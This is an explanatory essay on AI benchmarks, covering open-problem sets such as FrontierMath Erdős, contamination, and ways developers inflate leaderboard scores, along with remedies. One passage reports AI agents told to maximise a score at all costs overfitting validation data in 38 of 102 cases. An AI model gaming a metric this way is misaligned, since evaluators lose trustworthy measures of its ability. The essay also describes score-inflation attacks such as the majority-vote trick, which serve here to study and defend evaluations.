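Adamczewski and Bloom avoid most impossible tasks by accepting a formal proof of either a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair test item. The only impossible items are conjectures that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms. Formal proof also covers general statements, which HorizonMath can't include.

Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were unsolved in August 2026, he chose those he found most difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a person could publish a solution in a high-level journal. The chosen problems became 68 formal conjectures. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

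A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them, so chance is a poor explanation for its successes. Without those repeated attempts, the difference between two and none could easily be chance.

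Including further attempts, some with larger budgets, the total rose to five solved conjectures, three more than the benchmark score. The further attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Most of the money went on attempts that solved nothing, including 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. One of the three extra solutions came from the benchmark run. The harness had calculated GPT-6 Astra's costs using an older model's prices, which gave it almost twice the intended budget, and it disproved a third conjecture for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit.

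Requiring formal proof makes the budget tighter than the length of a written proof suggests. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, later took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines were needed because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

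Some of the 68 conjectures are also related, so a single advance could count more than once. Three are rival answers to the question about colouring the plane, so proving one would disprove the other two and add 4.4 percentage points, more than GPT-6 Astra's whole score. Another seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might help with several of them.

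Three other collections involve different compromises. *Formal Conjectures* has far more open problems, but they vary in importance. OEIS Open is also larger, but the mathematical significance of its conjectures is uncertain. UQ, short for Unsolved Questions, goes beyond formal mathematics by taking unanswered questions from Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues consider it unreliable as a measure of progress because some questions are ambiguous, its verifiers are brittle, and it depends on volunteers to judge answers.

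### What "unsolved" guarantees

The guarantee against memorisation assumes that the problem really is unsolved. *Formal Conjectures* froze a set of 100 open statements for comparing models and has since reclassified 17 as solved, including 3 that turned out to have been settled in the literature already. Those 3 solutions might have been in a model's training data.

A few mislabelled problems distort scores most when models genuinely solve very few, and the same is true of formal statements that are accidentally too easy. The benchmark's owner can correct the scores after finding a mistake, but may not find it for years.

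Even a correctly labelled problem may have most of its solution in print. An example is the oldest conjecture that GPT-6 Astra disproved, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

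Earlier mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough. The training data did not contain this proof, but it did contain decades of work on the question. Using that work hardly counts as cheating, since human mathematicians also build on partial results. But the absence of a complete solution from the training data is weak evidence of how much the model had to add.

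The guarantee also lasts only until someone publishes a solution, because later models may train on it. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had not reached that point by 29 October 2026. The latest training cutoff published for any tested model was then June, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures. Their remedy for later models is to drop every conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

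This keeps the comparison free of contamination but discards most of its information. Suppose a new model's training data ends after GPT-6 Astra's two solutions appeared. The filter then removes both conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra's score falls from 3% to zero. Any earlier model's score also falls to zero, because the filter removes every problem it solved. The remaining problems can show that the new model solves something its predecessors didn't, but they can't rank those predecessors against each other.

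Failures remain useful for longer. Epoch AI points out that if a later model can't solve a problem that an earlier one could, the later model is probably weaker at mathematics, especially if its training data contained the solution.

### Difficulty and novelty

Benchmark designers can make generated problems harder by changing a setting, but they can only guess how hard an unsolved problem is. Wang and colleagues sorted their unsolved problems into three levels, from those that known techniques could probably solve to those that would need a major breakthrough. The six solutions so far fit this ordering, with three at the easiest level, three at the middle level and none at the hardest, but they are too few to confirm it.

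The Erdős conjectures give more reason for doubt. Bloom chose all 68 for their apparent difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra disproved one in all six attempts, once for only $47. Others that seemed no harder remained unsolved after every attempt. A problem may have stayed open because it is deep, or because everyone who worked on it expected the opposite answer.

The budget per attempt is the closest thing these benchmarks have to a difficulty setting. Two of the five conjectures GPT-6 Astra solved never cost more than $271 to solve, excluding failures on other problems, while the other three cost at least $363 each. Raising the limit from $300 to $700 would have raised its best possible score from two to five. A benchmark's owner can adjust the budget to separate models that solve the same problems at different costs. But a larger budget can't help with problems that no model can solve, and nobody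 knows which problems those are.

It is also hard to judge how much new thinking a solution contains. Bloom has criticised using his website as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. He estimated that, by August 2026, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as important as the 68 he selected. Success on those 68 is more meaningful, but he accepts that some may have surprisingly simple solutions.

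A proof checker passes routine and brilliant arguments alike, so it can't help with this. Mathematicians have to read the proofs. After an initial look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of the conjecture about networks used three different arguments, while its two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same. They expect that reaching a firm view will take time.

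Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* draws a similar distinction. It describes even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 as applications of known techniques, and treats inventing new theory to solve a problem as a further step. Nobody can tell whether a problem requires new theory until someone solves it. Success on an unsolved problem shows that a model can produce new mathematics, but the score doesn't distinguish a clever combination of old ideas from a new one.

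Sometimes it isn't clear whether a model has solved the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran a proof-finding system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The system settled nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously solved only four of the problems. In another problem, the answer depended on which definition of "density" Erdős had meant. Bloom therefore chose one precise statement for each question in the new benchmark, usually the hardest version.

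### How fast the supply runs out

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives the best indication of how quickly models can use up open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that an unreleased model was given about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372 of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234, or 6% of all the problems posed) and proved special cases of another 27%.

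The effort per problem was modest, so a developer could repeat the exercise with every new model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The release is unusual because it includes the number of problems attempted. Companies have often announced successes without saying how many problems their models failed to solve, so readers couldn't calculate a success rate. But the release is not a substitute for a benchmark. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only ten results came with the prompts.

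The release also solved many of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. By 29 October, less than two months after the benchmark's launch, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. The next table compares this with other sets of open problems.

| Set of problems | Size | Solved | Share | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath, unsolved problems only | 103 | 6 | 6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9%, or 6% in full | One unreleased model |
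| *Formal Conjectures*, frozen set | 100 | 17, of which 3 were already settled | 17% | Anyone |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 17 | 25% | Anyone |
| OEIS Open | 492 | 144 | 29% | Claude Opus 4.8 |

These shares can't be used to rank the sets by difficulty, because some sets had one attempt per problem and others had the attention of the whole field. It is still striking that a quarter of Bloom's hand-picked problems were solved so quickly, when OpenAI's model made progress on only 9% of its much larger set. The subject may be part of the reason. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes Erdős problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes, so a benchmark built from them may run out of unsolved problems sooner than one from another field.

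If each new model solved 9% of the problems still open, half would remain after about seven models. At 25%, it would take two or three. The true rate won't be constant, because the easiest problems get solved first, which slows the decline, while better models speed it up.

Recent results suggest that models are improving fast enough to solve long-standing open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) lists the Riemann hypothesis among dozens of open problems solved in a few months. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* reports that in the same month the model solved 15 open problems in three days, with proofs checked in Lean. A problem's fame and age no longer make it a safe choice for a benchmark that has to last for years.

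Benchmark owners can add new problems, but the replacements may not be as good. Bloom has already taken the Erdős problems he considered most difficult and interesting, so a second selection from the other 584 or so would be weaker by his standards. *Formal Conjectures* keeps adding problems from many sources and publishes new frozen sets. Each new set of open problems starts with every model at 0%, so a model's score depends on which set it took and how long other people have had to work on its problems.

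Some kinds of problem can be reused after a model solves them. When a model sets a record in HorizonMath, the benchmark's owner can make that record the new target. This works as long as there is room for improvement, but each gain may be smaller than the last, and any improvement counts as a pass, however small.

Other problems come in infinite families. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by four, and *Formal Conjectures* gives 668 as the smallest size for which nobody has found one. A computer can check a proposed grid of that size in moments by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. Whenever someone finds a grid, the benchmark can move to the next open size. The family is almost a generator of unsolved problems with adjustable difficulty, but a single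 general method for building the grids could solve all of them.

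## Can developers inflate a score without seeing the test items?

A developer can inflate a score without seeing any test items through the number of model versions it tests, what it learns from their scores, and how it trains them beforehand. Secrecy limits who sees the items, and a verifier decides which answers pass, but neither restricts these practices.

### Choosing the best of many versions

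Any score on a limited number of items is partly luck. If a model's true ability is p and the test has n independent items, the typical size of this luck, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true ability is 50%, its score on a 500-item test has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A single version is as likely to score too high as too low. But if a developer tests 27 equally able versions and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. The excess is about 3.4 points with ten versions and about 7.2 points with 1,000.

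These figures assume that each version's luck is independent. But versions of the same model tend to get the same items right, so their scores are correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the excess by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in five versions of a small Qwen model. It was 0.46 when they treated items as the random part of the test, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects, such as law or chemistry, as random. These correlations would reduce the 4.5-point excess to 3.3 and 1.3 points respectively.

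Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. They examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. The number of versions therefore matters most for the other three leads, one of which would stop being convincing if the developer had tried three versions.

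### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, as Agent Island does. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

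How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues ran simulations but report inconsistent gains, with about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning just under 52% of votes against an equally strong model.

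Part of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one gives users a better model, and Arena considers this a benefit of private testing. Only the part of a version's lead that comes from luck is misleading. To isolate that part, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer exploits that noise by publishing the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model were 38 points apart, which could reflect both luck and quality.

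The operators' stronger argument is that people keep voting after a model's release. If a model was lucky in its first 3,000 votes and then collects another 27,000, the early votes are only a tenth of the total, and an 11-point boost shrinks to about one point. A fixed benchmark doesn't correct for luck in this way, because rerunning the same model on the same items mostly repeats the same lucky results.

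In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Arena said that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases. This stops a developer from advertising one version with another's score, but it doesn't help if the developer releases the version that scored highest by luck. For developers that test more than ten versions at once, Arena later planned to label the model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules, under which Arena would publish every score permanently and limit developers to, for example, three private versions at a time.

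Another remedy is to have developers rank their own models. Under the rule in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), if a developer ranks model A above model B, B's corrected score can't exceed A's. If Cohere had ranked the copy that received 1052 first, the other copy's score would have been corrected from 1069 to 1052, so Cohere would have gained nothing by entering it. The rule works only if developers rank their models honestly, and they sometimes have reason not to. The paper therefore also considers a version in which enough votes can override the developer's ranking.

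Ratings also depend on the other models in the pool, so limiting how many versions a developer can submit doesn't prevent every manipulation. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding ten copies of the most favourable model typically moved a model up one to seven places, though one rose from 19th to 4th.

### Learning from earlier scores

A developer who uses scores to decide what to build next can gain much more than one who only picks the best result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compare the two situations. If a developer fixes k versions before seeing any scores, then with probability at least 1 − d, every score is within

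√(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

of that version's true ability. With 500 items and d = 0.05, this is about 6 points for one version and 10 points for 1,000. A thousand times as many versions don't even double the possible error, because k appears only inside a logarithm.

This guarantee fails if later versions depend on earlier scores. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 1,000 programs that answer at random. Each program applies a different arbitrary rule to the wording of the question, so the developer doesn't need to read the questions. By luck, some programs score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer then reverses every answer from the programs that scored below 50%, so that all 1,000 lean slightly towards the correct answers and score about 51.8% on average.

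The developer then submits a final program that takes a majority vote of the 1,000. The vote combines their slight leanings, so this program scores about 87%, although it would score only 50% on new questions. The best of the 1,000 random programs would have scored about 57% on its own.

As long as the gain is small, it grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of programs and n is the number of test items, so four times as many programs produce twice the gain. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the same growth rate for attacks of this kind. On a 500-item test, a developer can gain several points with a few dozen scores.

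Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm to withhold the information that such attacks need:

1. The organiser records the developer's best published score.
2. When a new version arrives, the organiser scores it privately.
3. If it beats the record by more than a fixed step, such as one point, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step, and updates the record.
4. Otherwise, the organiser just repeats the old record.

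The developer in the example would learn almost nothing from the Ladder, because only a few of the random programs would beat the record by a full point and the developer couldn't tell which of the others had scored above 50%.

With one-point steps, there can also be only about 100 improvements, however many versions the developer submits. This leaves far fewer ways for later versions to depend on earlier scores. For k submissions and n test items, the error bound is of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k but also shrinks slowly with n. With 500 items and 1,000 submissions, it still allows errors of over 30 points, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger tests.

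The Ladder did much better than this in experiments. An attack that badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard produced only a small bias in the Ladder. For real entries in a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, the Ladder's ranking didn't differ significantly from the usual one.

Developers can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also can't eliminate the luck in choosing the best of many versions. Blum and Hardt prove that any scoring method's worst-case error is at least on the order of √(ln k / n) for k versions and n test items, even if the versions are fixed in advance.

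### Why long-used test sets held up

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public scores with results on final, unused test sets in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial inflation. Researchers had expected repeated use to ruin popular test sets, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had described Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of the problem.

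Two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, held up similarly well when researchers built new test sets for them by repeating the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the results. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but mainly because the new images differed from the old ones, and the models still ranked in roughly the same order.

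Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five datasets. In each run they tried 30 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best one twice, once by its score on the test set and once by its score on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods led to the same score in 48% of runs, almost always because they had picked the same settings. Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. This doesn't show that rankings would hold if only one developer did so, or if developers tried thousands of settings instead of 30.

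One explanation for the limited damage is that models trained for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so testing another one reveals little new about the answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that the attack is harder when each item has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000, while the random programs above had two.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation: successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for the peculiarities of one test set. They had AI agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, then gave new agents a summary of the best method in at most 32 tokens. The new agents largely matched the original results without access to the validation data. In a separate experiment, agents that learned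 only whether each attempt had beaten their previous best, as in a stricter version of the Ladder, did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

The same agents behaved very differently when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on unseen data. Test sets seem to stay reliable through years of ordinary research because researchers mostly make sensible, general choices, so that record offers little reassurance about a developer or automated agent that deliberately pursues the score.

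### Training on the kind of task in the test

A developer can also prepare a model for the type of question in a test, for example by training it on questions from a known generator. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They show that it can completely change a comparison between models, though they don't consider it cheating.

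Researchers tested 56 language models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. None of the models had been given the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. For the same amount of computing power used in training, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

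This suggests that the newer models' main advantage was more practice with such tasks. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave copies of the larger older models the extra training and compared them with the originals. The extra training created gaps of 9 and 22 points, similar to those between old and new models. Training both groups on the same data then removed the gaps.

Another experiment makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. In ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, a model's answer is normally the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage in this format, but they led by 12 points when the researchers listed the same options as lettered choices. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the gap was 11 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably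 just better at multiple-choice tests.

The remedy is to give all models the same preparation before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This means two benchmarks ordered a typical pair of models the same way about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

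Equal preparation could also reduce the incentive to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses benchmarking as a game in which each developer decides how much to spend on raising its score. Under current rules, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing how much it spends. Under some conditions, equal preparation gives the game exactly one stable outcome, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

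However, the result depends on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same model on four datasets, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by over 16%. Their method needs only one question with a known answer. The model practises on that question, then on the test questions, where its most frequent answer to each is treated as correct. Before this practice, versions of a mathematics model with extra reasoning training scored 27 points higher on average than the original. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared, although versions that had learned from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept their lead.

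The evidence comes mostly from small or older open-weight models. Outsiders usually can't retrain the strongest commercial models in the same way, so they can't apply the remedy where it would matter most. Equal preparation shows which model is the best starting point for further training, but people who use a model as it is care about how well it works without that training.

### Harness and budget

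The ARC and HellaSwag results show that the format of a question can decide which group of models appears better. Other choices in the harness can matter even more, as the two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A developer can also test one model under many combinations of these choices and publish only the best result. Three prompts, three levels of reasoning effort and three sets of tools give 27 combinations, and picking the best of them adds the same kind of luck as picking the best of 27 models.

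Some of the improvement may be real, since users also benefit from a better harness. But a comparison between models becomes unfair when a developer tunes the harness for its own model and quotes a competitor's score from a standard harness.

Larger budgets have a similar effect. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each item, gets five independent attempts and needs only one success, it solves 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of them. This is a fair measure when users can also check answers and try again, as with formal proofs, but comparing it with another model's single-attempt score is misleading. Scores alone also don't show differences in cost, which can be large. In First Proof's third round, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than its core model did alone, but spent about fifty times as much.

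A benchmark's owner can set the same harness and budget for every model before testing begins. This makes the comparison fairer but may favour models that suit that harness. Reporting scores at several budgets shows whether a lead depends on a larger budget.

### What a fresh draw can remove

If a benchmark has a generator, the owner can draw new instances for every submission, which prevents some kinds of score inflation but not all. In some of the economic models that Truong and colleagues cite, the randomness this adds to scores discourages gaming.

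| Source of inflation | Does a fresh draw for each submission remove it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from earlier scores | Yes, for the particular instances | Nothing, unless the generator has patterns to learn |
| Publishing the best of many scores | No | Another draw after the developer has chosen a version |
| Training on the kind of task | No | The same preparation for every model |
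| Favourable harness or budget | No | The same settings for every model |

Drawing new questions prevents the majority-vote attack because a program's luck on old questions doesn't help predict the answers to new ones. It doesn't stop developers from raising a score by training on the task, since that prepares a model for new questions as well as old ones, as the training experiment on BeyondBench showed.

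Drawing fresh instances for each version is meant to discourage gaming, but it can increase the inflation a developer gets from choosing the best version. When 27 versions take the same test, they share some of their luck, which reduces the advantage of choosing the best one. If each version receives its own instances, their luck is independent and the expected excess returns to the full 4.5 points.

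The solution is to separate choosing a version from scoring it. The developer can test as many versions as it likes on practice draws, then has to name one. The owner runs that version on a new draw and publishes the result, which is no longer too high on average. This takes only one additional run, but it works only if the developer can't withdraw a disappointing result and enter again. Otherwise, the developer could pick the best of several final scores.

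## What can such benchmarks not measure?

Testing the developer's chosen version on newly generated tasks removes the part of its score that was due to luck, but the score still covers only tasks that a generator can produce and a verifier can check. That excludes much of the work people want from AI. A program can confirm that an oven fits a kitchen plan and that the doors open, but it can't tell whether the kitchen would be pleasant to cook in. Career advice and opinions about which experiment to run next are even harder to assess, because they contain almost nothing a program can check.

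*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) discusses how to test systems that assist physicists, whose work depends on judging which questions are promising and which assumptions to doubt. Designers can turn some of this work into checkable items, but the items don't capture all of it. Each of the following tests could run automatically on thousands of papers, but each would mark some good work as a failure.

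| Task | Automatic scoring | Good work that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest follow-up research for a paper | Look for the ideas in the paper's own, hidden list | A better idea that the paper's authors missed |
| Find a mistake in a paper | Plant an error and see if the system reports it | Reporting a real error that was already there |
| Reproduce a published result | Compare the final numbers | A correct number, if the published one is wrong |

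The first test is also easy to game, since a system that lists a hundred ideas will probably include the expected ones. The difficulty of the second depends on the instructions. If the tester says that the paper contains an error, the system only has to find it. Asking for an ordinary review is more realistic and much harder, because the system must also decide whether to object.

The alternative is to have people or AI judges grade the work, perhaps with generated criteria like PARAMETR-Bench's. Statistical methods can correct for an AI judge's mistakes using a sample of human verdicts. But Moritz Hardt explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human verdicts needed.

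### What 445 benchmarks claim to measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well published benchmarks establish construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers and a language model cut these to 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

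One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. A second review of 46 papers showed only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 22% didn't define what they were measuring, and almost half of the definitions in the rest were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 81% scored answers at least partly by exact matching. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

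Some of these problems arise because benchmarks use whatever questions are available. AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A high AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model calculates with large, awkward numbers.

About 43% of the benchmarks took some items from earlier ones. Bean and colleagues prefer new items, because old ones are more likely to be in training data and give the designer less control over the task and the scoring. Designers who reuse items should explain what they changed and report scores on both versions. The review recommends preparing for contamination by building a leak test into the benchmark, holding back some items, and checking whether the source material is common in training data. It also mentions using procedurally generated tasks to keep a benchmark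 up to date.

These are only two of the review's eight recommendations. Most of the others, such as defining the ability being tested and separating it from unrelated skills, apply just as much to a benchmark with unlimited new instances. The review's assessment of GSM8K depends on what the scores are used to claim. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, even though leaks have probably raised scores. They are less comfortable with treating the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

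The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so its percentages may not apply to some of the benchmarks developers quote most often.

### Checkable or realistic?

Checkable tasks are appealing partly because good alternatives are lacking. Abram suggests generating problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, because a system can look up the answers to solved problems, and unsolved ones may have no answer key. Realistic tasks often need graders, and if two graders disagree about which of two business plans is better, the result depends on the grader. Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that only checkable tasks allow a fair comparison.

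*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) surveys the complaint that the demand for repeatable scores pushes designers towards convenient formats such as multiple choice, where a model picks an answer instead of writing one. Gevers and colleagues suggest supplementing standard benchmarks with very small sets of tests drawn from real uses.

A simple formula shows when a noisy but realistic test is the better guide. Let v be the correlation between what a test measures and the practical ability of interest. Let r be the test's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. The correlation between the scores and the practical ability is then

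v√r.

A puzzle benchmark with v = 0.5 and perfect reliability reaches 0.5. A realistic test with v = 0.9 and reliability of 0.6 reaches about 0.70, and it remains the better guide until its reliability falls below about 0.31.

However, the formula assumes that errors are random, whereas leaks and gaming favour whichever developer trained on the items or learned what the graders like. A realistic test with public items can therefore be much less trustworthy than its reliability suggests, a good reason to want protected, checkable tasks. But defenders of those tasks also need some estimate of v, and only 31% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

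Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, thinks both sides are right because they have different uses in mind. One side uses benchmarks to guide research, and the other wants to know whether a system is ready for a particular setting. A developer choosing between two training methods needs a precise comparison and can accept an artificial task. A hospital deciding whether to let a model answer patients' questions needs to know how often the model gives dangerous advice, which its rank among competitors doesn't show.

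### Hardt's case for rankings

Hardt defends benchmarks mainly as tools for ranking models. He accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and distort the picture of what models can do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they worked anyway because rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores don't.

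His evidence comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and trucks, but popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on the far bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If rankings are this robust, an artificial benchmark can still identify the better method.

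Hardt doesn't think this argument transfers easily to language models. The image models all learned from the same training set, while language models differ in how well their training prepared them for the test. He therefore favours preparing them equally, as described in the previous section.

Combining language models' results on many tasks into one ranking also creates a problem familiar from voting theory. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A wins by 4 to 5. Then two weaker models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth on that task. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now wins, although neither has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but the result then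 depends on how the benchmark scales each task.

### Do puzzle scores predict practical performance?

The direct way to test whether scores on generated puzzles predict performance on practical jobs is to run the same models on both and compare the rankings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, then compared the rankings on the 48 that were neither saturated nor distorted by formatting problems. Their results are indirect evidence and can't settle the question, because none of the benchmarks uses generated puzzles or involves more than a single exchange with the model.

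Benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension ranked the models fairly consistently. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other. A good puzzle benchmark would therefore plausibly predict performance on quite different tasks too. But the prediction might work only because some models are better at nearly everything. If so, it wouldn't show that the puzzles measure reasoning in particular.

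How a benchmark scores answers also mattered. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) that used multiple choice, exact matching of written answers, or AI judges. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same thing. When they grouped the formats into AI judges and everything else, testing the same thing added nothing to the prediction. Generated puzzles use exact scoring, while advice and writing usually need a judge, so agreement among exactly scored benchmarks may not extend to advice and writing.

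BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. One question asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The correlation between BBQ's accuracy score and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

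A strong correlation across many models can also be misleading about the best ones. The open models in this experiment ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and almost any test can tell the smallest from the largest. Suppose that puzzle scores and practical scores correlate at 0.8 across all models, but the leading models' puzzle scores are spread over only a quarter of the usual range. If the unexplained variation in practical scores stays the same, the correlation among the leaders is

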